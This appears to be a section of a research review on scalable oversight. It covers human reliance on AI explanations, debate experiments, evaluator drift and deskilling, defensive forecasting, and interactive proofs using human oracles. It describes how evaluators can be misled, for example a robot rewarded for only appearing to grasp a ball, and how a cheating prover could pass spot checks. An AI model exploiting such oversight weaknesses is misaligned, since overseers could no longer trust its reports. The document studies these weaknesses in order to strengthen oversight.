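Even without such training, people often follow a convincing wrong answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each participant judged 20 claims with one kind of help or none. The AI explanations came from an early version of ChatGPT, which judged 78% of the claims correctly.

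| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, the explanation raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the passages did, and people took one minute per claim with it instead of two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who saw it did worse than those with no help. Showing them the passages as well did not significantly reduce this harm.

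Explanations for both answers made people less dependent on ChatGPT, but also somewhat less accurate when it was right. If people kept reacting as they did in the table, explanations for both answers would produce more right verdicts overall than a single explanation only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. The Wikipedia passages would do better than a single explanation if ChatGPT were right less than about 70% of the time.

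In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a model that answered three of the four correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

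Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by copying its answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, though it helped when the model was wrong. This is consistent with the break-even points from Si and colleagues' figures, because the model's 75% accuracy was above both.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. They saw GPT-4's answer before they began, and half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time. Doing the research raised participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

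Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment can't fully separate this bias from the effect of misleading evidence online, because it did not randomly assign anyone to research the questions without seeing an answer. A separate group of ten people who had no AI help also averaged 73%, and its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. This is weak evidence that seeing the answer held those participants back, because the separate group was so small.

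Hiding a model's answer from evaluators may not stop it from influencing them. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may guess what the model would say and lean towards it, an effect they call implicit consultancy. For example, someone checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals may start out inclined to believe it because it is usually right about other things.

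### Judges who hear both sides

Debate gives the judge a second AI system whose task is to expose the first one's mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in another 448, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer.

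Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The breakdown of the single-adviser sessions shows how strongly the adviser influenced people:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

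Wrong advisers persuaded about half of the judges to give up a right answer. Overall, judges ended up agreeing with 84% of right advisers and 63% of wrong ones. If we count final agreement as acceptance, the advantage is 0.21. Judges of debates chose the right side 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, an advantage of 0.40.

However, the advisers were wrong about half the time by design. If judges reacted the same way to an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be at least as accurate as with debate. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare debate with an adviser that argues for the answer it prefers. In 2025 they knew of no published experiment with a modern frontier model in which human judges using another method had beaten that baseline. The 70% estimate also depends on people's reactions staying the same, but Wen and colleagues found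 that training can make wrong answers more convincing.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that most people know little about. They recruited 507 people across five versions of the task, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate produced a statistically significant rise in accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left accuracy almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

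The nine-point difference in final accuracy between people who judged a debate alone and people who heard a single adviser could easily be due to chance, because the percentages suggest that the groups had only about 90 and 80 members. Part of the gain from debate may also reflect an unusually low starting accuracy. Combining the votes of several judges after a debate did better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5%, but letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Among AI judges without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

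How each side of a debate presents its case can also influence the judge. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Some debates were altered so that one side's presentation would appeal to a common bias. Across all the alterations, judgments shifted by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the altered side, whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single kind of alteration.

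Liu and colleagues had screened the altered debates with six AI judges, keeping a debate only if the alteration moved at least one judge towards the altered side and none away from it. This selected mildly for the AI judges' approval, and the effect carried over to people. If a similar shift applied to Carro and colleagues' judges, and only the wrong side benefited, their accuracy after a debate would fall from 57.6% to about 49%. The experiment did not test debates in which both sides use such methods, where the effects might partly cancel out.

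### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also influence what happens to the patient, which researchers call *outcome performativity*. Suppose that identical patients survive at a rate of 0.6 with a treatment and 0.1 without it, and that doctors treat only patients with an estimate of at least 0.3. If a predictor gives everyone 0.1, doctors treat nobody and 10% survive. Real outcomes then match simulated ones, and no test on the files and estimates can distinguish the two better than chance. If a predictor gives everyone 0.6, doctors treat everyone, 60% survive, and the predictor passes the same tests. Both predictors are therefore outcome indistinguishable, even though survival is 50 percentage points lower with the first.

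If doctors instead reserve the treatment for patients with an estimate below 0.3, no estimate is correct, because any estimate below 0.3 leads to 60% survival and any other estimate leads to 10%. Schools face this problem when they predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then help them, because successful help makes the prediction look wrong.

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, adapt outcome indistinguishability to such cases. Their predictor gives a separate probability p(x, d) for each case x and each possible decision d, such as 0.6 with treatment and 0.1 without. A decision rule h chooses a decision for each case, and a loss ℓ scores the result, for example by giving 1 for a death and 0 for a survival. For every rule and loss in the chosen classes, the predictor must satisfy

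| E[ ℓ(x, h(x), o) ] − E[ ℓ(x, h(x), õ) ] | ≤ ε

where o is the real outcome after decision h(x), and õ is an outcome simulated with probability p(x, h(x)). The rule by which a person reacts is now part of the test.

Suppose there are two equally common types of patient and two drugs. Patients have a 0.8 chance of surviving with the drug that matches their type and a 0.2 chance with the other. A predictor puts the chance at 0.5 for every patient and drug. If doctors choose drugs at random, half of the patients survive in both the real and the simulated files. But if doctors match drugs to types, 80% of real patients survive and only 50% of simulated ones, so a class that includes the matching rule exposes the predictor's error.

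Kim and Perdomo add a second condition, which applies the same comparison to the rule f that looks best according to the predictor itself. Together, the two conditions show that following the predictor's advice is nearly as good as following any rule h in the class:

real loss of f ≤ predicted loss of f + ε ≤ predicted loss of h + ε ≤ real loss of h + 2ε

The middle step holds because f has the lowest predicted loss. With ε = 0.02 and deaths as the loss, the predictor's advice leads to at most four more deaths per 100 patients than the best rule in the class would.

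The rule f queries the predictor on every possible decision. In the correction loop, this could multiply the predictor's size at each step, as queries about invented patients did. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by making the predictor compute the probabilities for all decisions at once. Its size then grows only polynomially with the number of decisions and the size of the rules and losses.

If d is the estimate that the doctor sees, rather than a treatment, the true probability of survival already includes the effect of the doctor's reaction, so the designer doesn't have to know what that reaction is for the guarantee to hold. But the reaction must stay the same. If doctors come to trust the program more, the same patient with the same displayed estimate may have a different chance of survival, and the guarantee no longer applies.

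The learning method also needs data from a trial that assigns decisions at random. If d is a displayed estimate, the hospital would have to show doctors randomly chosen estimates, which would be hard to justify for seriously ill patients. The predictions must not change who the patients are or what their files contain, and one patient's outcome must not depend on the predictions for others. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives car navigation as an example where the last condition fails, since a driver's travel time depends on the routes the program recommends to other drivers.

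### Effects on later judgments

Influence can also last beyond a single case. Suppose a reviewer first applies the test "survived" to every file. After a run of accurate predictions for patients under 60, they begin approving those patients' files without reading them. The reviewer now accepts a file if the patient is under 60 or survived. Accepting every younger patient's file adds equally to the acceptance rates for real and simulated files, so the reviewer's advantage comes only from the older patients. Against the predictor that the correction loop produced, that advantage rises from about 0.04 to 0.086, even though the reviewer reads fewer files. The new test is outside the original class, so the guarantee no longer covers this reviewer.

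If a reviewer's judgment is influenced by the outputs they review, a class of tests covers that reviewer only if it contains every test they might adopt after any sequence of outputs. Someone who relies on the reviewer to catch faults needs a detection rate that holds after every sequence. Measuring people on their first few cases doesn't show that either requirement is met.

To test whether a debate affects later judgments, Carro and colleagues asked some participants afterwards about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original claims before the debate and 58.4% on the related claims after it. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over. If it does, a misleading debate could plausibly have lasting effects too.

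Predictions can also affect the data used to train later models. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes earlier work in which heavy reliance on a model's predictions led to more false positives when the model later trained on cases it had already predicted. Training on reviewers' verdicts could cause a similar problem if the model's earlier outputs influenced those verdicts.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

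A developer could account for people's mistaken beliefs when interpreting their ratings, instead of trying to prevent those beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts with an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rated it highly. Training on such ratings rewards the robot for looking successful. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can treat the same ratings as evidence that people value a real grasp.

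Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its *features*, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. Let tₖ be the extent to which feature k is really present, bₖ the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present, and rₖ how much the evaluator values it. Then

true value = Σ tₖ rₖ

rating = Σ bₖ rₖ

The developer knows the ratings, the beliefs and the true features, and has to find the values rₖ. Suppose there are two features, "grasps the ball" and "is near the ball". In one video the hand is near the ball without grasping it, but the evaluator believes both features are present and gives a rating of 10. In a second video, the evaluator sees that the hand is near the ball but empty, and gives a rating of 2. Being near the ball is therefore worth 2 and a grasp is worth 8, so the behaviour in the first video was worth only 2 rather than 10.

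From the first video alone, the developer would know that the two values add up to 10 but not what each one is. More videos of this kind would not help if the evaluator always believed that a nearby hand was grasping the ball. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs *complete* when the ratings leave no ambiguity of this kind about the value of any possible behaviour. One way to ensure this is to show the evaluator enough situations that the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about those situations. Individual beliefs can be wrong as long as together they separate the features that matter. Knowing in advance that some combinations of values are impossible can also remove the ambiguity.

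This approach requires the developer to know which features the evaluator cares about and what the evaluator believes after each observation. The evaluator's values must add up across features, and the basic theory assumes that ratings follow from beliefs and values without random error. The approach also treats beliefs as a fixed function of what the evaluator sees, so it doesn't cover someone whose interpretation of the same video changes after watching others.

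Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, so they let a developer use a different belief model if it *covers* the true one. A model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows. For example, a model with separate features for "grasps with the left hand" and "grasps with the right hand" can cover an evaluator who cares only about grasping, as long as it describes the evaluator's beliefs correctly. If the covering model is also complete, the developer can recover the true values from the ratings.

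Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain many of the concepts people use. They have not tested this on human evaluators. Even a model that predicted people's beliefs well on ordinary videos could fail once it was used to reward a robot during training, because the robot would tend to find behaviour whose value the model overestimates.

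## Checkers whose tests change over time

A class of tests describes reviewers as they were when someone wrote it down. If reviewers have since learned to spot something new, a proof that they will find no fault may no longer cover them. If they have lost skill, the proof still holds, but anyone who relies on them to catch faults is worse off.

### Skill lost

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one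 adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate on days without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The main rival explanation is that the doctors' work changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have seen different patients or worked faster, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long examinations took. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. But it was larger at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

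*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in no other study. A later trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row are comparable:

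| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their loss may be temporary. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

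In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder reading. Doctors who can count on software to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Anyone who relies on doctors to notice what the AI misses needs the audit without AI, because unaided detection can decline while the combined score stays good.

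### Skill gained

Other reviewers get better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people whether articles were written by a person or an AI model. Four people who did not use language models for writing recognised 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones, an advantage of 0.05. Five people who often used language models for writing recognised 92.7% and wrongly flagged 4.0%, an advantage of 0.89. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

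Russell and colleagues started with one frequent user who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, so the first result was probably not luck. This doesn't show that using chatbots made them better, because people who are good at noticing style may be more likely to take up such work.

A randomised experiment suggests that feedback helps checkers improve. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who learned the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for the rest. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per trial. People who got no feedback did not improve, and they made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Feedback may also have made people try harder,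 but effort alone would not explain why they improved over the trials. How often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy.

A checker's new skills can stop working when the AI changes. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts caught 86.7% of articles by GPT-4o but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer model, because the expert took o1-pro's contractions and slang as signs of a human author. When o1-pro had instructions to hide the usual signs of AI writing, this expert caught none of its articles.

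Performance may also change within a single session. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that people judging news texts improved over the first 15 to 20 items and got worse after about 30. This evidence is weak because about 98% of the texts were machine-written and the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments, or about two each, yet each supposedly judged at least five texts.

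### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers can also change their minds about what counts as a fault. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine software practitioners graded lists of well-known names that a language model had extracted from tweets. Five of them added or reinterpreted criteria as they went, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Two at first rejected any list with an entry that was not a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be. One of them twice marked a list as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

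A small change like this can greatly affect a guarantee. Suppose each list has three entries. Half of the human lists contain three proper nouns and half contain two. Half of the machine's lists contain three and half contain one. The test "all entries are proper nouns" accepts half of the human lists and half of the machine's, so its advantage is 0. The test "most entries are proper nouns" accepts every human list and half of the machine's, so its advantage is 0.5.

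However, people may not have changed their standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that they are reacting to peculiarities of the outputs they see. They may also have left the task vague at the start. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study of a browser agent, five of the twelve participants added items to their request after seeing the menu, which looks more like completing an instruction than revising a standard.

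These explanations have much the same consequence for a guarantee. A developer who asks reviewers for their criteria before showing them any outputs will get the wrong class of tests. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool that instead derives criteria from outputs people have already looked at. But if the criteria depend on the outputs, they can change again with a new version of the model. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that the criteria may never settle, however long people spend grading.

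### When to renew a certificate

Suppose a developer certifies a predictor with ε = 0.02 against a class that contains every reviewer's test. The reviewers then move away from the class by δ = 0.01 a month. By the earlier bound of ε + 2δ, their advantage is at most 0.04 after one month, 0.06 after two and 0.10 after four. If the developer can tolerate an advantage of up to B, and reviewers drift by r a month, the certificate needs renewing within

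(B − ε) / 2r months

With B = 0.10 and r = 0.01, that is four months.

The developer has to estimate r, and a small error in the estimate makes a big difference to the schedule. Suppose that after a month the reviewers' verdicts differ from those of the certified tests on 10 files out of 1,000. The estimate is 0.01, give or take about 0.006. If the true rate is 0.016, the certificate lasts only two and a half months, so a cautious developer would use the shorter period.

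To renew the certificate, the developer has to find out which tests reviewers use now, add them to the class, and run the correction loop again on fresh files. Repeating the loop with the old class would achieve nothing, because the predictor already passes those tests.

The schedule can be too strict for reviewers who are losing skill. A doctor who increasingly forgets to apply a test, and approves the file instead, moves away from the class of bounded tests. But if her lapses are random, they make her worse at telling real files from simulated ones.

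It can also be far too lax, because people do not always drift at a steady rate. Suppose a reviewer is checking the predictor that the correction loop produced for the two age groups. The reviewer has been applying the test "survived", which is in the certified class, but switches overnight to looking only for older survivors. The two tests disagree about every younger patient who survives, and those patients make up 40% of real files, so δ jumps from 0 to 0.4. Steady drift of 0.01 a month would take more than three years to reach that level. The reviewer's advantage rises to 0.086, as in the earlier examples, which is above the certified tolerance of 0.05.

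One person's discovery can also spread to everyone else. Only one of Russell and colleagues' experts noticed that AI models tend to reuse certain names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet articles contained the name Emily or Sarah. That observation can be passed on in one sentence. Such a discovery can't be predicted from a record of slow drift over the past year, so no renewal schedule based on that record can protect against it.

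### Correcting the predictor after every case

*Online* methods instead keep adjusting the predictor as outcomes come in. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes this process as a betting game. Each day a tester announces a rule S(p), which gives the size of their bet for every possible forecast p. The forecaster then chooses p, and the outcome y turns out to be 1 or 0. The tester gains S(p) × (y − p), so a positive S is a bet that the forecast is too low.

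If S is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, the forecaster can always stop the tester from gaining. If S(p) = 0 for some forecast p, the forecaster chooses p and there is no bet. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster says 1, which cannot be too low. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster says 0. This works even if an opponent picks the outcomes after seeing the forecast.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, turn this into an algorithm that handles many tests at once. Each test has a feature φⱼ(x, p), a number that may depend on the case x and the forecast p. For the test "survived and is under 60", the feature is 1 for patients under 60 and 0 for the rest. The algorithm keeps a running total Gⱼ of past errors for each feature, starting at 0, and repeats four steps:

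1. For the new case x, form S(p) = Σ Gⱼ φⱼ(x, p).
2. If S(1) ≥ 0, forecast 1. Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0.
3. If neither holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so find a forecast in between where S(p) = 0.
4. When the outcome y arrives, add φⱼ(x, p) × (y − p) to each total.

Take two features, the constant 1 and the forecast p. Suppose all past forecasts were 0 or 1, 16 patients with a forecast of 0 survived, and 10 with a forecast of 1 died. The first total is 16 − 10 = 6 and the second is −10. So S(p) = 6 − 10p, and the algorithm forecasts 0.6.

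The sum of the squared totals is 6² + 10² = 136. After a forecast of 0.6, it rises to 136.2 if the patient survives and 136.5 if the patient dies. A forecast of 1 would have risked raising it to 146. In general, the algorithm's choice of p ensures that (y − p) × S(p) is never positive, and the sum can then grow by at most M² per case, where M² is the largest possible sum of the squared features. After T cases no total can exceed M√T, so

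average error for each feature ≤ M / √T

For a feature like "under 60", this average error is the matching test's advantage on the past cases. Perdomo and Recht therefore describe the result as an online form of outcome indistinguishability. The result also covers tests that combine the listed features, but the bound is larger for combinations that give those features more weight.

### Many groups at once

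The same algorithm can provide an online version of multicalibration, the earlier requirement that forecasts be right on average for every group at every forecast level. Each feature then stands for one group and one range of forecasts, such as "under 60, with a forecast near 0.3". Setting the feature to 1 at a forecast of 0.3 and lowering it gradually to 0 at 0.2 and 0.4 keeps it continuous.

With such overlapping ranges, each group a patient belongs to adds at most 1 to the sum of squared features. If no patient belongs to more than four groups, M is at most 2, however long the list of groups. After 10,000 patients, the average error for each feature is then at most 0.02. As with the original definition, this allows larger errors in small groups. If 10% of patients fall in a particular group and forecast range, the average error among them could still be 0.2. Lowering that limit to 0.02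 would take a million patients.

### Sharp thresholds

Many rules are not continuous. A hospital might treat every patient with a forecast below 0.5 and nobody else. Vovk and colleagues discuss an old example from Philip Dawid that shows why this matters. In it, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If 1 means the patient survives, a tester who accepts survivors with forecasts below 0.5 and deaths with forecasts of 0.5 or more will accept every real outcome but at most half of the simulated ones. No fixed forecasting method can reduce this tester's advantage below 0.5.

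Randomisation solves the problem if the outcome cannot depend on the draw. The forecaster can toss a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. The tester then accepts the actual outcome half the time, whatever it is. The tester accepts simulated outcomes 49% of the time, so the tester's advantage is 0.01.

Without randomisation, the forecasts in Dawid's example get ever closer to 0.5. Vovk and colleagues point out that someone who can read forecasts only to a limited precision would see nothing wrong, because they could not tell which side of the threshold a forecast was on. This probably describes most people who read a number off a screen, but not a doctor whose software turns the number into a red or green label. If the doctor treats patients according to the label, the outcome depends on the coin toss, so randomising no longer helps.

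### Tests that arrive later

In Vovk and colleagues' game, the tester may announce a completely different rule every day. Perdomo and Recht's algorithm can allow this too, if each reviewer has their own feature and updates it whenever their test changes. The M/√T bound still holds because its proof uses only the past totals and the current features. It holds even after a sudden insight, if the reviewer announces the new test before the next forecast. But people often cannot describe their own test, or they recognise a fault only after seeing the forecast.

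The bound covers reviewers who change tests without announcing it only while they move among tests on the original list, and it weakens with each switch. The errors that count towards a reviewer's advantage between two switches are the difference between two running totals, each of which may be as large as M√T. After k switches, the average advantage is therefore at most (2k + 1) × M/√T. With M = 2 and 10,000 patients, that is at most 0.02 for a reviewer who never switches, 0.06 after one switch and 0.18 after four.

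A developer can also add tests as people think of them, but the protection takes time to build up. Suppose the developer adds a test after 10,000 patients and M stays at 2. Errors left over from the older tests can slow the correction of errors on the new one. In the worst case, bringing the new test's average error below 0.05 takes about 4,900 more patients, compared with 1,600 if the algorithm had started from scratch.

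M must be finite even if the number of features is infinite, so the developer still has to set a bound in advance on the combined size of all the features that might ever be used. If no combination of the features can express a test, that test has no protection until someone adds it.

### What an average leaves open

The bound also applies only to the average over past cases. If the algorithm's only feature is the constant 1, it just repeats the last outcome. When patients alternately survive and die, it can be wrong about every one of them while its average forecast matches the survival rate almost perfectly. A tester who looked at the previous patient's outcome would see the problem at once, but the list doesn't include that test.

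Perdomo and Recht stress that the guarantee doesn't cover the future unless one also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Vovk and colleagues tried a version of their method on 1,000 random zeros and ones, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly, but only after some of the zeros had arrived, and they rose in the same way after some of the ones had arrived. A certificate issued once covers the next patient, on average, if that patient comes from the same population as the files. The online guarantee doesn't need that assumption, but it doesn't cover the next patient.

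The algorithm also can't correct for an outcome until that outcome is known. That works for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but a hospital that predicts five-year survival would wait five years for its first correction, and its reviewers could change many times before then.

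## Proofs that treat human judgment as a black box

Every guarantee so far requires a description of the checkers, such as a class of tests or a bound on their reliability. Other researchers avoid this requirement by expressing the task as a computation that queries people along the way. They treat those people as a *human oracle*, a black box that answers each question by an unspecified process.

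*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every clause matters, and only human judgment can settle whether a clause is acceptable. If the contract has 10,000 clauses, the full computation consists of asking a lawyer about each one and combining the answers. The goal is to check an AI system's claim about the result while asking lawyers far fewer questions.

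### Guarantees for every oracle

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. The proof is complete if an honest prover can usually convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if every prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. The proof *relativizes* if these guarantees hold no matter which oracle the computation consults.

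*How to Avoid Debate* quotes AISI's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. We can ask a person questions, but we can't write the person out as a circuit and reason about its gates. The claim is a rule of thumb for tasks that depend on human judgment, and it excludes the best-known result on interactive proofs.

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These expressions agree with the logic at 0 and 1, but the verifier can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as 5 or 17, which makes false claims easy to catch. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three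 points, so if the prover misstates such a polynomial in arithmetic modulo 101, a verifier who tries one random number will notice at least 97% of the time.

This fails when the computation consults a doctor. The doctor can say whether to treat a patient who smokes (1) or one who doesn't (0), but has no answer for a patient whose smoking status is 17. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that the theorem itself is false for a random oracle, so a cleverer proof would not help.

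### Two debaters

Debate, which Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, does relativize. Suppose Alice claims that, for some treatment, every possible complication has a response that gives a plan the doctor would approve. With ten options at each of the three steps, there are 1,000 possible plans. Alice names a treatment, Bob names a complication, and Alice names a response. The doctor then judges only that plan. Alice can always make choices that lead to approval if the claim is true, and Bob can always prevent approval if it is false.

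The doctor sees only an ordinary plan, so the method works whatever the doctor's opinions are. With enough rounds, the method covers every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, for any oracle.

But the debater arguing for the truth has to find the right arguments. If Bob overlooks the one dangerous complication, or has no reason to mention it, a false claim wins. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which argues for the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already acknowledged that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. The experiments with human judges described earlier measured how people react to arguments, so they do not test this assumption about the debaters.

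Finding the right moves can also take too long. With 20 stages of ten options each, there are 10²⁰ plans, and in the original theory the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove that assumption for tasks that someone can write as a computation of T steps. They use the cross-examination described earlier, except that the steps Alice writes out include her predictions of people's answers. The verifier still checks only the step Bob disputes. The honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of questions to people doesn't grow with T, so checking a longer contract doesn't take more of a lawyer's time.

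The theory also allows people's answers to vary randomly. Alice then predicts a probability, such as a 90% chance that a lawyer would approve a clause. The debaters jointly draw an answer, with a 90% chance of approval, so that neither controls it, and the computation continues. If Bob disputes the 90%, the verifier asks people the question repeatedly. If the true figure is 70%, about 40 answers would usually reveal the difference. The answers must be independent, so people can waver, but the method doesn't cover cases where their answers depend on what they read before.

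All of this requires the debaters to spell out their reasoning in steps that people could judge. If a model has found a shortcut that no person can follow, an equivalent argument broken into steps that people can judge may be too long for anyone to write.

### One wrong answer

A single-prover system would not need an honest opponent, but it cannot save much questioning on every computation that consults an oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some computations of t steps, the verifier must ask a number of questions proportional to t. This is true however many messages the prover and verifier exchange, and even if a cheating prover has limited computing power.

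To see why, suppose the contract is acceptable only if lawyers would approve all 10,000 clauses. In one world they would, and in another they would reject a single clause, chosen at random. A cheating prover in the second world can behave exactly like an honest prover in the first by pretending that the lawyers approved that clause. If the verifier asks the lawyers 500 questions, there is at most a 5% chance that one of them concerns the bad clause. Otherwise the verifier sees the same thing in both worlds. A verifier who accepts true claims at least two-thirds of the time must therefore accept this false one more than 61% of the time.

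In a debate, Bob would just name the bad clause. Barbara and colleagues make the argument rigorous for oracles with random answers.

### Spot checks

*How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, gives proofs that need only one prover for computations in which one wrong answer from the oracle cannot change the result. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To pass off a false result, a prover must therefore falsify more than that fraction of the answers.

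Suppose a false result needs more than 2% of the answers to be wrong. The prover writes down an answer to every question. The verifier picks some of these at random, puts the same questions to people, and rejects the result if any answer differs from the record. The chance that n checks all miss the wrong answers is less than 0.98ⁿ, and

0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049

With 149 checks, a false result therefore passes less than 5% of the time, whether the computation involves 10,000 questions or ten million. In general, keeping the rate below 5% takes about 3/ε checks, or about 3,000 at ε = 0.1%. If a single wrong answer among 10,000 can change the result, the verifier has to check 9,500 of them, which is the problem Barbara and colleagues identified.

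As with the random checks of the conference schedule, the prover must fix the whole record before learning which entries the verifier will check. In one protocol in the paper, the prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, and can later reveal any entry and show that it matches the fingerprint. The prover must also show that the computation produces the claimed result from the recorded answers. This part involves no human judgment, so ordinary proof methods work.

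Sometimes an early answer determines which questions come next, so a false one leads to questions that would never come up in an honest run. The definition of robustness allows for this by comparing each recorded answer with how people would answer the question that actually came up.

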